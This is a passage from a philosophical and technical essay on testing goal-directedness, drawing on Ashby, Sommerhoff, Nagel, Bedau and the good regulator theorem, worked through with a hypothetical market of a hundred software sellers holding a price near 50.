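The probability of 0.2 was the same for each subgroup whatever the others did. In many groups it would depend on the others, because a strategy that works with one set of partners fails with another. Ashby showed how much such connections matter by generating random systems. Every variable affected itself and every other variable, with strengths drawn at random from the whole numbers between −9 and 9, and he calculated whether each system would settle. A single variable settles about half the time and a pair about a quarter of the time, and the chance keeps falling as the number of variables grows. He concluded that one should assume a large system is unstable unless there is evidence that it is stable.

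Stable parts don't guarantee a stable whole either. In one of his examples, each of three variables settles on its own, and so does every pair, but all three together diverge. In another, a stable system becomes unstable when one variable is held fixed. Testing the sellers one at a time or in pairs therefore tells us little about whether a hundred of them will hold a price steady, and freezing one agent to see what it contributes may destabilize the rest.

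Ashby admitted that a homeostat with a hundred units, all connected to each other, would have no practical chance of becoming stable. An infant could not learn to behave like an adult that way. He concluded that a large brain must consist of parts that are partly and temporarily independent, so that one can adapt without undoing what another has learned.

Later simulations mostly support Ashby's claims. Franchi (2013), in *Homeostats for the 21st Century?*, simulated the original machine and confirmed its results overall, although he thought Ashby's claims about adaptation needed to be weakened slightly. Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, used a simulated homeostat to control a robot. The homeostat took longer to reach equilibrium with more units and less time with fewer connections between them.

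Battle then built a physical robot with two units, one for each motor, and no direct connection between them. Each unit could affect the other only through the robot's movements and what its light sensors detected as a result. The robot still reached stable ways of moving. Sellers who never exchange a message likewise affect each other through the price, so a lack of communication between agents does not show that they are adapting separately.

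### Where a blind search stops

Battle's robot also shows the main weakness of the test. Its essential variable was the amount of light reaching it. Every three seconds, the robot drew new settings at random if the light had fallen below a minimum. Battle counted a setting as stable if it survived for a minute. One such setting made the robot circle the lamp in reverse, taking about 6.7 seconds per lap, and an observer would probably say it was keeping close to the light. But many of the other settings that survived just made the robot spin on the spot. This kept the light constant, so the search stopped there too. Battle called these solutions degenerate because he was interested in robots that seek a goal, but they met his condition equally well.

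Sellers who try new rules only while the price is swinging could stop at 50, 59 or 80. To tell whether sellers are restoring a price of 50 or only looking for a steady price, the observer needs a price that is steady but outside the limits. Raising costs by 10 provides one, because the price then settles at 59. Sellers who react only to swings will keep their rules, while sellers with limits at 48 and 52 will try new ones until the price is back within those limits. Ashby could not have run this test on the homeostat, because its magnets always came to rest at the centre, within their limits.

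Whether such a search amounts to a purpose depends partly on where the limits come from. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) interprets Ashby's theory as an account of systems that reorganise to preserve their own norms, which comes close to saying they have their own purposes. This is plausible for a living thing, because natural selection has tied its limits to its survival, but less so for the homeostat, which has a limit at 45 degrees because Ashby built the relay to close there. If he had chosen 30 degrees, the machine would have stayed within that limit instead. *Mortal Computation* (2023) stresses that the parts of the homeostat that do the selecting don't understand what they control.

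Even for animals, Di Paolo asks how an essential variable could go out of bounds without killing the animal and, if it can, in what sense it is essential. Ashby's answer was to put the value that sets off a change well inside the fatal one. But that value then shows only where the system begins to respond, not whether it matters for survival. In the market, a limit of 52 would show that the sellers change their rules when the price passes 52. To learn why, the observer would have to find out what happens to them, or to their owners, at higher prices.

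The observer also has some freedom in deciding what counts as a change of rule. Ashby pointed out that the homeostat, like the automatic pilot, has one permanent pattern of behaviour if the observer counts its settings as part of that behaviour. It appears to reorganise itself only to somebody who watches the magnets and leaves out the switches. A seller's program might contain a list of ten strategies and an instruction to move to the next one whenever the price leaves its limits. That program never changes, although the seller's offers do. The observer should therefore write down beforehand what will count as the rule, for example how many units the seller offers at each number on the screen.

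### Systems that settle without a goal

Ashby later went further, arguing in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) that any isolated system with unchanging laws will in time develop forms adapted to their surroundings. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reprints the core of the argument. Systems generally go to equilibrium, and most of the states a system could be in are not equilibria. As a system settles, it therefore moves from many possible states to a few, leaving some and staying in others. Ashby calls this selection, although nobody is selecting: "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection."

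Ashby noticed in 1952 that occasional random disturbances remove some of the settings that an ultrastable system would otherwise keep. If the system rests close to a limit, a small disturbance can push it past the limit and start a new search, but the same disturbance would not do this to a system resting in the middle. After enough disturbances, the remaining settings are mostly ones that keep the system well away from its limits.

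The same thing could happen in the market. Suppose that the hundred agents start with random rules and are left alone for a year, and each changes its rule whenever it loses money. The combinations of rules under which agents kept losing money will have disappeared. An observer arriving at the end of the year would see a hundred rules that fit together and a steady price that recovers from the usual variations in demand. Any set of rules that had lasted the year would look as though someone had designed it to hold the price it had settled at, whatever that price was.

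In his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi says that Ashby's ideas have merit but that some of his claims are overstatements, because certain chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never come to rest. He would replace "equilibrium" with "attractor", a set of states, possibly a cycle, that a system approaches and then does not leave. With that change, the warning still applies to a market whose price follows a regular cycle.

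Settling can only remove rules that failed under the conditions the population met. If demand varied by up to 20 units during the year and costs never changed, nothing has removed the rules that would let the price rise with costs. The observer should therefore raise costs, and can do so in several copies of the market, each starting from different random rules.

If the price is only where the rules happen to settle, the copies will end near the price that the new costs justify, or at different prices from one another. If a price outside 48 to 52 makes the agents change their rules, every copy that recovers will end inside that range. Suppose that copies without this trigger were equally likely to settle anywhere between 40 and 80. Each would then have a one in ten chance of landing between 48 and 52, and three copies would all land there only one time in a thousand.

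## Testing for directive correlation

A set of rules that has survived a year of changing demand will fit the conditions it met. Sommerhoff defined this kind of fit in *Analytical Biology* (1950), intending the definition to cover "the various forms of purposiveness found in nature", as Wallenmaier quotes him. He based it on the idea of an appropriate response, one that suits the circumstances and leads to some result. The test depends on what the response would have been in a different environment, so the system's history doesn't matter. Tugby notes that on theories of this type, even a system that came about by accident could have a goal, as long as its parts now work together in the right way.

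### Sommerhoff's definition

The definition involves four things at three times. At t₀, something happens that will affect both the system and its environment. Sommerhoff called this common cause the coenetic variable. At t₁, the environment is in state E and the system makes a response R. At t₂, E and R together produce a result G, which he called the focal condition.

His example is an anti-aircraft gun that aims itself. At t₀ it detects an aircraft on a certain course, at t₁ its barrel points in a certain direction, and at t₂ the shell hits. Wallenmaier, who retells the example, treats the gun's own position as the environment. That fits the definition badly, because the environment has to vary with the coenetic variable and the gun doesn't move when the aircraft turns. The aircraft's path after t₀ is a better choice. Wallenmaier's example from physiology is clearer. A rise in the surrounding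 temperature warms the body and makes the person sweat more, and the two effects together leave the body's internal temperature normal.

Suppose the aircraft can turn left, fly straight or turn right, and the gun can aim at any of these paths. Only three of the nine combinations of path and aim produce a hit. The gun passes the test if it aims at whichever path the aircraft takes and would have missed with either of the other two aims.

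In the version Wallenmaier quotes, the definition has two clauses. One requires that any change in the coenetic variable, within a certain set of values, changes both the environment and the response. The other requires that the resulting values form two matched lists, such that "all pairs of corresponding members, but no other pairs" bring about the focal condition. In symbols, let e(c) and r(c) be the environment and the response that go with the value c of the coenetic variable. Then for any two values c and c′ in the set,

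e(c) and r(c′) together bring about G if and only if c = c′.

This line also covers the requirement that both vary. If the response were the same for c and c′, swapping the two responses would change nothing, so a mismatched pair would still bring about G.

According to *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index page to Ashby's journal, Ashby put the idea into set theory in 1958 and tried another way of writing it in 1959. He also indexed the 1958 pages under "regulation" and "coordination". The connection is clear because his game for explaining requisite variety also uses a table with disturbances down the side and responses across the top.

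The definition covers combinations that may never occur. A gun jammed pointing left will hit an aircraft that turns left, but it would have missed one that turned right. The words "no other pairs" exclude the opposite case, in which a battery of guns fills the whole sky with shells and hits the aircraft whichever way it turns. All nine combinations produce a hit, so it makes no difference where any gun is aiming.

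### Matched and mismatched pairs in the market

In the market, suppose that some buyers change their plans on Monday. By Thursday the buyers want a certain number of units and the agents supply a certain number, and on Friday the observer reads the price. Let D be the number of units the buyers would take at a price of 50, and S the number the agents supply. Every unit of D above S raises the price by 1, so

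p = 50 + D − S.

For three levels of demand and three levels of supply, the prices are:

| | S = 480 | S = 500 | S = 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 480 | **50** | 30 | 10 |
| D = 500 | 70 | **50** | 30 |
| D = 520 | 90 | 70 | **50** |

The three matched pairs keep the price at 50, and the other six leave it at least 20 away from 50. A population that supplied 480, 500 and 520 units as demand changed would satisfy the definition exactly.

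The original agents supply 482, 500 and 518 units, so the table for them is slightly different:

| | S = 482 | S = 500 | S = 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 480 | **48** | 30 | 12 |
| D = 500 | 68 | **50** | 32 |
| D = 520 | 88 | 70 | **52** |

The agents fail if the focal condition is a price of exactly 50, because only one of their three pairs reaches it. They pass if it is a price between 48 and 52, because all three of their pairs reach it and the other six pairs do not.

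The words "no other pairs" also rule out disturbances that are too small. If demand varied only between 498 and 502, the agents could supply 500 units throughout and the price would stay between 48 and 52, so their slight changes in supply would make no difference to the result. With these bounds, the levels of demand must be more than about 2.2 units apart for the definition to apply, and no more than 20 units from 500 for the agents to pass.

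An experimenter who can restart the market from the same point can produce the mismatched pairs instead of calculating them. The experimenter records what the agents supply when demand is 480, restarts the market with demand at 520, and has the trading platform use the recorded supply. If the price goes to 88, the agents' real response was necessary.

This replay can expose causes of a steady price that the observer hasn't thought of. If the buyers have signed year-long contracts at 50, all nine combinations give 50 and the agents fail the test, as they should, because their supply doesn't affect the price. In the earlier example with a price ceiling of 50, agents who follow their own costs appear to hold the price there when demand rises. But when the experimenter replays a supply of 482 units at a demand of 520, the price is still 50. The observer learns that something other than the agents'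 response is holding the price down, without having to guess what.

### Choosing the common cause

In Sommerhoff's scheme, the result does not feed back to the response, so the scheme covers groups that a test for negative feedback misses, such as sellers who hear on Monday that demand will rise on Friday and prepare for it. The news is the coenetic variable, and it is correlated with both the higher demand and the larger supply. The sellers pass the test if they would have prepared less for a smaller increase. Sellers who decided in January to sell 500 units all year fail, because their response doesn't vary.

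A group that pursues a result without ever reaching it also fails the test. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. The sellers whose price swings between 70 and 34 every day may all be trying to bring it to 50, but none of their responses achieves this, so the observer has no matched pairs to put in the table.

In the tables, demand is the coenetic variable. If costs take its place, the original agents fail, because their price follows their costs.

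It is less obvious how a population that did defend the price would pass. To keep the price at 50, the agents have to supply 500 units whatever their costs are, so their supply doesn't vary, and the definition requires a response that does. The observer can get around this by describing the response as the difference between what the agents supply and what their costs would justify at a price of 50:

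| Change in cost | Supply that costs justify at 50 | Adjustment needed to hold 50 | Adjustment by the original agents | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 590 | −90 | 0 | 41 |
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| +10 | 410 | +90 | 0 | 59 |

Under this description, a defending population makes the adjustments in the third column and passes the test. But the January sellers would also pass, because they keep supplying 500 units when their costs change. They don't respond to costs or to anything else, and only a change in demand reveals this.

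A verdict should therefore name its coenetic variable, as in "the agents' supply is directively correlated with demand, for changes of up to 20 units and a price within 2 of 50". Sommerhoff's definition requires only that some coenetic variable exists, so, taken literally, it would allow the original agents to pass with demand as their only coenetic variable.

An accidental common cause can satisfy it too. Suppose that buyers want 20 more units at night and 20 fewer during the day, and that electricity prices make each unit 2.22 cheaper to supply at night and 2.22 more expensive during the day. The agents, each following its own costs, then supply exactly 520 units at night, 500 in the evening and 480 during the day, and the price is always 50. The time of day is a common cause of demand and supply. The three matched pairs of demand and supply keep the price at 50, and the other six would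 not. The agents pass the test because the electricity company's prices happen to suit the buyers' habits.

Powers's stability factor would also wrongly indicate control here, because supply and demand move together in this market even though nobody is controlling anything. The experimenter can prevent this by setting demand at random every hour, so that the time of day no longer predicts it. High demand during the day would then bring the price to 54, and low demand at night would bring it to 46.

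### Nagel's directively organised systems

Nagel's version, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), does not require the common cause. He describes a system by several variables, each limited to the values that the system's parts can physically take. Some combinations of values put the system in its goal state. A "primary variation" is a change in one variable that would take the system out of that state if the others stayed the same. The system is directively organised if the other variables then change so that it stays in the goal state or returns to it. Nagel requires that only one combination of the other variables does this for each value of the first, which resembles Sommerhoff's "no other pairs".

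In the market, a 20-unit rise in demand is a primary variation, and the agents' extra 18 units are the change that makes up for it.

Sommerhoff compares an environment and a response at one moment, while Nagel follows a system from one moment to the next, so Nagel's version is easier to use on a record of prices and sales over time. It also covers disturbances that start inside the population, such as when a breakdown leaves some agents' machines idle and the other agents make up for it. But Nagel's version doesn't require a common cause, so it gives the observer no reason to ask what else might have changed supply and demand together. It is therefore no better at ruling out the accident with the electricity prices.

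### Could the response have been different?

A pendulum satisfies both definitions. When a gust of wind pushes the bob aside, gravity pulls it back. In Sommerhoff's terms, the gust is the coenetic variable, the bob's displacement is the environment, the restoring force is the response, and hanging at rest is the focal condition. If the bob weighs 10 newtons, the restoring force is about 0.9 newtons when the string is 5 degrees from vertical and about 1.7 newtons at 10 degrees, so the force is right for the angle whatever the gust does.

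The six mismatched combinations are possible for the gun, because a barrel can point left while an aircraft turns right. The pendulum can't produce a mismatch, because as long as its weight stays the same, a bob at 10 degrees can't have the force it would have at 5 degrees. The words "no other pairs" therefore exclude nothing in the pendulum's case, and it passes the test automatically.

Nagel's 1977 lectures deal with this by requiring "orthogonal", or independent, variables, and Sommerhoff's later work contains a similar requirement. As Bedau reports the requirement, the value of each variable at a given moment must be compatible, within certain limits, with any value of the others at that moment. When Watt's governor is disconnected, "any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms", in Nagel's words, because no law of nature relates the two. The pendulum fails the requirement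 because gravity relates its displacement to the force, and the ball in a bowl fails for the same reason.

The governor has to be disconnected because, as Bedau points out, the response in a working system always balances the disturbance, so the two are not independent. Applying the independence condition to a connected governor would exclude nearly everything with a goal.

Bedau also considers whether the pendulum fails to qualify because the link between disturbance and response is so simple and direct. He imagines a pendulum with a very indirect link. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon and swings over an electromagnet powered by a generator at a distant waterfall. The temperature of the band, and so its length, depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. It is still a pendulum with no goal. Similarly, each of the hundred agents may run an intricate program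 to get from a price to an offer, but if the result is always 0.5 + 0.09p units, the program's complexity is no evidence that the group is defending anything.

The independence condition is more promising, but software agents seem to meet it automatically. No law of nature requires an agent to offer 5 units when the price is 50. Its owner could have given it a different rule, and an experimenter can disconnect it from the price, after which any offer is compatible with any price. This is true both of agents that defend a price of 50 and of agents that follow their own costs and have no goal for the market price. The condition excludes pendulums because physics fixes how they respond, but it can't exclude a market of programs, whose responses physics doesn't fix.

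An observer could make the condition stricter by treating the programs as fixed. Given its rule, an agent that sees a price of 50 can only offer 5 units, just as a pendulum bob at 10 degrees can only be pulled back by one particular force. The original market would then fail the test, but so would a self-aiming gun, a thermostat, and a hundred agents whose owners had programmed them to hold the price at 50.

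An observer could instead hold fixed each agent's costs and its aim of making money for its owner, and ask whether the offers could still have been different. In the original market they could not, because any other offer would mean turning down profitable sales or selling at a loss. Agents who hold the price at 50 by agreement could have agreed on 55 instead. This version separates the two populations, but the observer has to know what the members are trying to do, which the cybernetic tests were meant to make unnecessary. Otherwise, the observer can only look for signs of the members' aims, by raising costs or by waiting to see whether the group ever moves to a new price.

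The condition also depends on what people know. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* that it concerns variables that no *known* law of nature connects. Suppes, who had studied with Nagel, reports that he accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961, Nagel had observed that physicists before Newton regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed, and later physicists did not. He thought it an open question whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

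A steady market could stop counting as goal-directed in the same way. To someone who doesn't know the owners' costs, the agents' offers might seem independent of demand yet remarkably well matched to it. An economist who knows the costs can calculate both the offers and the price. If this calculation counts as a known law, the market is no longer goal-directed once the economist has made it, although nothing in the market has changed.

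### Measuring degrees in bits

The tests so far give only a pass or a fail. Nagel suggested measuring degree by the range of disturbances that a system can handle, which is easy to apply to the market. With a gain of 9, the original agents keep the price within 2 of 50 for demand changes of up to 20 units either way. With a gain of 99, the limit would be 200 units, if the agents had enough machines.

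Wallenmaier objects that this measure, like the definitions behind it, applies only to systems that never make a mistake. In the body, a hormone will probably reach its target but may not, and he wanted a measure that could handle probabilities. He took it from the theory of variety, which resembles information theory. If an outcome can take several values with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, its variety is

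P₁ log₂(1/P₁) + P₂ log₂(1/P₂) + …

and the unit is the bit. An outcome that never changes has a variety of 0 bits, two equally likely outcomes have 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. The observer can compare the variety that would reach the price if the agents did nothing with the variety that reaches it when they respond.

Suppose D is equally likely to be 480, 500, 520 or 540, which is 2 bits of disturbance. Frozen agents supply 500 units whatever D is. A second population defends a price of 50, but its machines can supply at most 520 units. The original agents have no such limit and follow their own costs.

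| D | Price with frozen agents | Price with limited defenders | Price with the original agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 30 | 50 | 48 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 520 | 70 | 50 | 52 |
| 540 | 90 | 70 | 54 |

Frozen agents let all 2 bits through to the price, because each level of demand leads to a different price. The defenders cope with three of the four levels, so the price is 50 with a probability of ¾ and 70 with a probability of ¼. Its variety is

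¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

They have therefore regulated 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits. No population with the same machines could do better, since 520 units can't meet a demand of 540 at a price of 50.

If all prices between 48 and 52 count as the same outcome, the original agents also let 0.81 bits through, because their price leaves the bounds once in four times. The measure doesn't reflect that they miss by 4 and the defenders by 20. If the observer counts 48, 50, 52 and 54 as four different outcomes, the original agents let all 2 bits through and seem to regulate nothing, although their price varies by 6 instead of 60. The observer should therefore choose the bounds, like every other part of the test, before calculating bits.

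The result also depends on how often each disturbance occurs. If D were 540 only one time in a hundred, the defenders would let through just 0.08 bits. But the price would still go to 70 that one time, which might matter most to the buyers.

Unlike Sommerhoff's definition, the measure can handle agents that sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that a population with enough machines matches demand exactly nine times out of ten and otherwise supplies 500 units. It fails Sommerhoff's definition because it doesn't always match demand. The price is 50 with a probability of 0.925, and 30, 70 or 90 with a probability of 0.025 each, which gives 0.50 bits of variety. Wallenmaier would separate the variety caused by the disturbance from the variety that the agents add, which he calls noise. If demand stayed at one level, the agents' mistakes would still make the price vary, by 0.35 bits on average over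 the four levels. Only the remaining 0.15 bits depend on which level of demand occurred. An observer who saw the price jump now and then might blame the buyers, although most of the variety comes from the agents.

A market with year-long contracts at 50 lets 0 bits of disturbance through, so it seems to be a perfect regulator. Wallenmaier discusses the same problem using a thermos flask. He defines efficiency as the share of the variety that control removes, and by this measure a perfect flask scores 100 per cent. He then multiplies efficiency by the variety that reaches the controller. The result for a flask is 0, because no controller responds to anything. The product also distinguishes between two perfectly efficient systems when one handles 6 bits of disturbance and the other only 3.

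In the market, the variety in the agents' supply measures how much variety reaches them. The limited defenders supply 480, 500, 520 and 520 units, which is 1.5 bits. They remove 59 per cent of the variety in demand, so their score is 0.59 × 1.5, or about 0.89 bits. The sellers with contracts supply 500 units every time, so their score is 0. The 59 per cent is based on all the variety left in the price, which is simpler than using Wallenmaier's formula. That formula counts only the variety that reaches the output through the controller, so it would give a different efficiency.

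Changes in cost are harder to handle. Suppose that each unit's cost changes by −10, 0, +10 or +20 with equal probability. Frozen agents keep the price at 50, because costs affect the price only if the agents pass them on. With the original agents, the price becomes 41, 50, 59 or 68. By the earlier calculation, they have regulated 0 − 2 = −2 bits, since all the variety in the price comes from their own responses. Agents who defended a price of 50 would score 0, because the price doesn't vary when the agents are frozen, which leaves no variety to remove. They would get no credit for selling units at a loss to hold the price.

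A better comparison is with agents who follow their own costs, because that is the explanation the observer is trying to rule out. Those agents pass 2 bits of the variation in cost on to the price, so the price defenders regulate 2 bits and the original agents none. With the four levels of demand, agents who follow their costs pass on only 0.81 bits. Defenders with enough machines would keep the price at 50 every time, but only 0.81 bits would count as evidence that they were defending it.

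## Judging a pass: whose goal it is, and whether it is a goal

Suppose a population of sellers has kept the price close to 50 through changes in demand and costs, and the observer has ruled out a price ceiling, long contracts and a lucky pattern of electricity prices. The sellers as a group defend the price, but the goal they are carrying out may belong to somebody else, such as the operator of the trading platform. Some philosophers would also deny that defending an outcome is enough for anything to have a goal.

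### Four markets with the same joint response

The tests treat the offers of all hundred agents as one joint response, so they can't show how the agents produce it. In the original market, the joint response is 50 + 9p units, and each agent offers 0.5 + 0.09p units because its costs justify that amount. Three other populations could offer the same total.

In one case, every agent aims at a price of 50. It offers 5 units at that price and 0.09 units more for every 1 the price rises above 50. Its offer at price p is therefore 5 + 0.09(p − 50) = 0.5 + 0.09p, which is also what an agent that follows its costs would offer, so nobody could tell the two apart by their offers.

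In another, an operator aims for a price of 50, and the agents don't know about this goal. Every hour the operator reads the price p, calculates 500 + 9(p − 50), and orders each agent to sell an equal share of that amount.

In the last population, the agents divide the work between fifty watchers, who see the price but have no machines, and fifty sellers, who have machines but can't see the price. The watchers report how far the price is above or below 50, and each seller offers 10 units, plus 0.18 for every 1 the price is above 50 or minus 0.18 for every 1 below. Together the sellers offer 500 + 9(p − 50) units, though no agent could hold the price alone.

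If demand rises by 20 units, the price goes to 52 in all four markets. If costs rise by 10, it goes to 59 in the original market and stays at 50 in the others, whose offers don't depend on costs. That unchanged price shows that something in these three markets is holding a target, but not who or what.

### When some members drop out

When some agents in a group stop working, the rest may do more without caring about the common result, as happens in an ordinary market. Members making up for one another therefore does not by itself show that the group has a goal.

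Suppose 20 of the original agents stop supplying. If the other 80 went on selling 5 units each, there would be 400 units for sale and the price would rise from 50 to 150. But the higher price makes it worthwhile for them to sell more, so the market settles where

550 − p = 80(0.5 + 0.09p) = 40 + 7.2p, which gives p ≈ 62.2.

Each remaining agent now sells about 6.1 units, so together they replace 88 of the 100 missing units. They sell more because the extra units have become profitable. The departure of the other 20 agents has raised each remaining agent's earnings after running costs from 137.5 to about 205.

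| Who aims at 50 | Price if demand rises by 20 | Price if costs rise by 10 | Price if 20 agents stop supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52 | 59 | 62.2 |
| Every agent | 52 | 50 | 62.2 |
| The operator | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| The watchers, on behalf of the sellers | 52 | 50 | 81.3 |

The price goes to 62.2 whether every agent aims at 50 or none does. Losing 20 agents is another disturbance, with d = 100 and a gain of 7.2, and the members compensate as far as their gain allows. The operator's agents compensate completely, because the operator orders the remaining 80 to sell 6.25 units each, yet none of them has a goal for the price. Where the agents divide the work, the result depends on who leaves. Losing 20 sellers raises the price to about 81, but losing 20 watchers changes nothing as long as the others keep reporting.

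### What the members know and want

To tell these populations apart, an observer needs evidence about individual members. The observer can copy a single agent into a market where the other 99 follow their own costs, then raise everyone's costs by 10. The price settles at about 59. At that price, an agent that aims for a price of 50 offers 5.8 units, although some of them cost more than they bring in, while its neighbours offer 4.9 each. One of the operator's agents waits for orders and receives none, and a seller without watchers offers 10 units whatever the price is.

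The observer can also cut the links between members and then raise demand by 20. If every agent aims for a price of 50, the price still rises only to 52. If the sellers have lost their watchers, or the agents have lost their operator and follow their last orders, they keep offering 500 units and the price rises to 70.

A third experiment is to change the target itself. If the operator replaces 50 with 55 in the formula, the price moves to 54.5. If every agent has its own target, changing one agent's target moves the price by less than 0.05, and the experimenter has to change all hundred to get the same result. This matters to anyone who wants to stop a population from holding an outcome, because one change is enough only in the operator's market.

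The profit an agent gives up is evidence of what it wants. When costs have risen by 10 and the price is still 50, an agent that sells 5 units earns 87.5. If it cut its sales to 4.1 units while the others held the price at 50, it would earn 92. An agent that is free to do this but doesn't gives up 4.5 to help keep the price down. It may do so because it wants the price at 50, or because its owner told it to cooperate. If the agent is software, an observer can often read the owner's instructions, and can change them to see whether the agent's offers change.

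Even with all this evidence, it is partly a choice whether to say that the group has the goal. A hundred agents that each aim at 50 have a hundred goals with the same content. The operator's agents are tools, unless the observer counts the operator as part of the system. The market with watchers and sellers is the strongest case of a group with its own goal, because neither the watchers nor the sellers could pursue it alone. The case would be stronger if half the watchers could report only prices above 52 and the other half only prices below 48, since no member would then have the whole target. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) think that an agent's boundary, what it is trying to do and how it does it do not seem to be inherent properties of the system.

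### Goals and the good

Bedau, who used pendulums and bowls as counterexamples to definitions of goals by a system's dynamics, concluded in 1992 that such definitions leave out value. A marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl has no goal because its return does nobody any good. He then imagines an animal that senses whether it is upright from the position of a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, and people who put a marble in a bowl on a table to find out how stable the table is. The marble moves as before, but it now serves the animal's goal of keeping its balance or the people's goal of measuring the table's stability.

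Bedau gives a counterexample to the objection that the marble gets its goal from becoming part of a more complicated system, not from value. A solar system with many moons and comets could contain a simple part that returns to equilibrium, but neither the part nor the whole would have a goal.

He also separates what is good for a thing from what interests someone. A person may care whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving it a goal, and undiscovered species have goals that nobody has taken an interest in. To benefit, a thing must have interests that don't depend on what anybody else wants. Water is good for a plant. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

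On this view, a goal belongs to whoever benefits from it. The operator's market is like a steam engine with a governor, which benefits the people who use the engine, so the goal is the operator's. Bedau gives no theory of which things have interests of their own, so it is hard to say whether a hundred agents together are more like a plant, which has interests, or a whirlpool, though their owners and buyers certainly have them.

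But benefits are easy to find in a market. The steady price in the original market helps buyers plan their spending, although nobody defends it. Bedau describes value as only part of what the marble lacks, so an observer who adopts his view still needs the rise in costs to exclude this market. His condition may also exclude too much. The sellers who kept machines free for a nonexistent customer benefited nobody, but they would have cleared those machines again whenever outsiders filled them. Anyone who wanted the machines would face the same resistance whether or not Bedau would call keeping them free a goal.

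### The capacity to make mistakes

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that biological activities are directed at goals because they can go right or wrong, judged by whether they are reliable, accurate, timely and effective. A marble, by contrast, can't make a mistake, since it comes to rest wherever the forces on it balance.

Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can't detect an injury itself, but react to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes to the blood. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a marker. Because the marker is separate from the injury, either can occur without the other, so a clot can form when it should not and block an artery, or fail to form when someone is bleeding. They don't require the system to have beliefs or desires, and they distinguish being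 goal-directed from having a goal. That would suit a group whose members don't represent what they jointly hold steady.

In the market, the number on the screen is a marker for the price. Suppose the screen shows a price that is 5 too high. Agents that aim at a price of 50 then offer too much, and the real price falls to 45.5, which is a mistake by their own standard. Agents that follow their costs make the same offers and bring the price to the same 45.5, but their mistake is selling some units below cost. To know which mistake the agents have made, the observer must already know whether they care about the price or their profits.

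The idea is more useful for separating a group's goal from its members' goals, because a group can fail when none of its members does. Suppose every watcher reports accurately and every seller responds as agreed, but the reports take a day to arrive, so the price swings more and more widely. If the population then changes how it works, for example by having each seller respond less to each report, and stops changing once the price is steady near 50, it has corrected a mistake that no single member made. This is better evidence of a group goal than members making up for one another, provided the change was triggered by the price and not by falling earnings.

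Some goals also need an internal standard. Birds build nests before they have chicks, and Hill and colleagues argue that in such cases the animal must work towards a standard of what counts as finished. Sellers who clear machines for a customer who hasn't arrived must also have a standard for when to stop, such as a count of 40, and the observer can look for it in their instructions and messages.

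### Goals that keep a system going

Other philosophers and biologists ask where the standard comes from. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, derive it from the way living things maintain themselves. The heart and the rest of the body depend on each other, so a heart that pumps too slowly fails by a standard that the body itself creates. They say that behaviour with a goal has to begin in relation to that goal, adjust to disturbances or change strategy, and end in a meaningful way, by succeeding, persisting or giving up. They don't think a single habit is enough. It keeps itself going, but they consider it more like a parasite than a subject until it belongs to a web of habits that depend on one another.

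*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) objects to treating any system that returns to a preferred state as an agent. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but their norms have different origins. A user gives a thermostat its purpose, whereas a cell makes and repairs the parts that keep it alive, and so has norms of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson also distinguish having a goal from being an agent, and say that agency requires anticipating possible futures and acting on them.

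Suppose the owners would shut down all hundred agents if the price fell below 40. Keeping the price at 50 then keeps the population in existence, much as regulating blood sugar keeps an animal alive. But the owners still pay for the electricity, repair the machines and replace agents that fail. A population would come closer to having its own goals if it bought its electricity with its earnings and started new agents when old ones failed.

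Even so, self-maintenance seems too narrow a condition for having a goal. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that some animals sacrifice themselves, so not every goal serves the survival of whoever pursues it. A thermostat turns up the heating when somebody opens a window, even though its user chose the temperature. An observer who knows that the operator chose the price of 50 knows whom to ask to change it, but the population holds that price against a rise in demand just as strongly whoever chose it.

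### Does a good regulator need a model?

If a population is good at holding a price, one might expect something inside it to represent the buyers. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove this for regulators in general, including the brain, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

Conant and Ashby start from Sommerhoff's scheme. A system can be in various states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds to each state, possibly at random, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The regulator is optimal if the outcome has the smallest possible entropy, which is the variety in bits from the previous section. It is simple if it varies its response only when there is a reason to. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. Its response is therefore a function of the state, which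 is what they mean by a model.

The market illustrates the proof. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 480, 500 or 520 units at a price of 50. The population matches demand when it is 480 or 520, but when it is 500, the population tosses a coin between supplying 500 and 520. The price is then 50 with probability 5/6 and 30 with probability 1/6, so its variety is 0.65 bits. If the population always supplied 500 when demand was 500, the price would never vary and its variety would be 0 bits. Whenever a regulator meets the same state with responses that lead to different outcomes, it can reduce the variety by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common, so a regulator that does not do this cannot be optimal. If two responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one and become simpler without doing any worse.

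To shorten the proof, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. They also allow the probabilities of the states to change, but only slowly.

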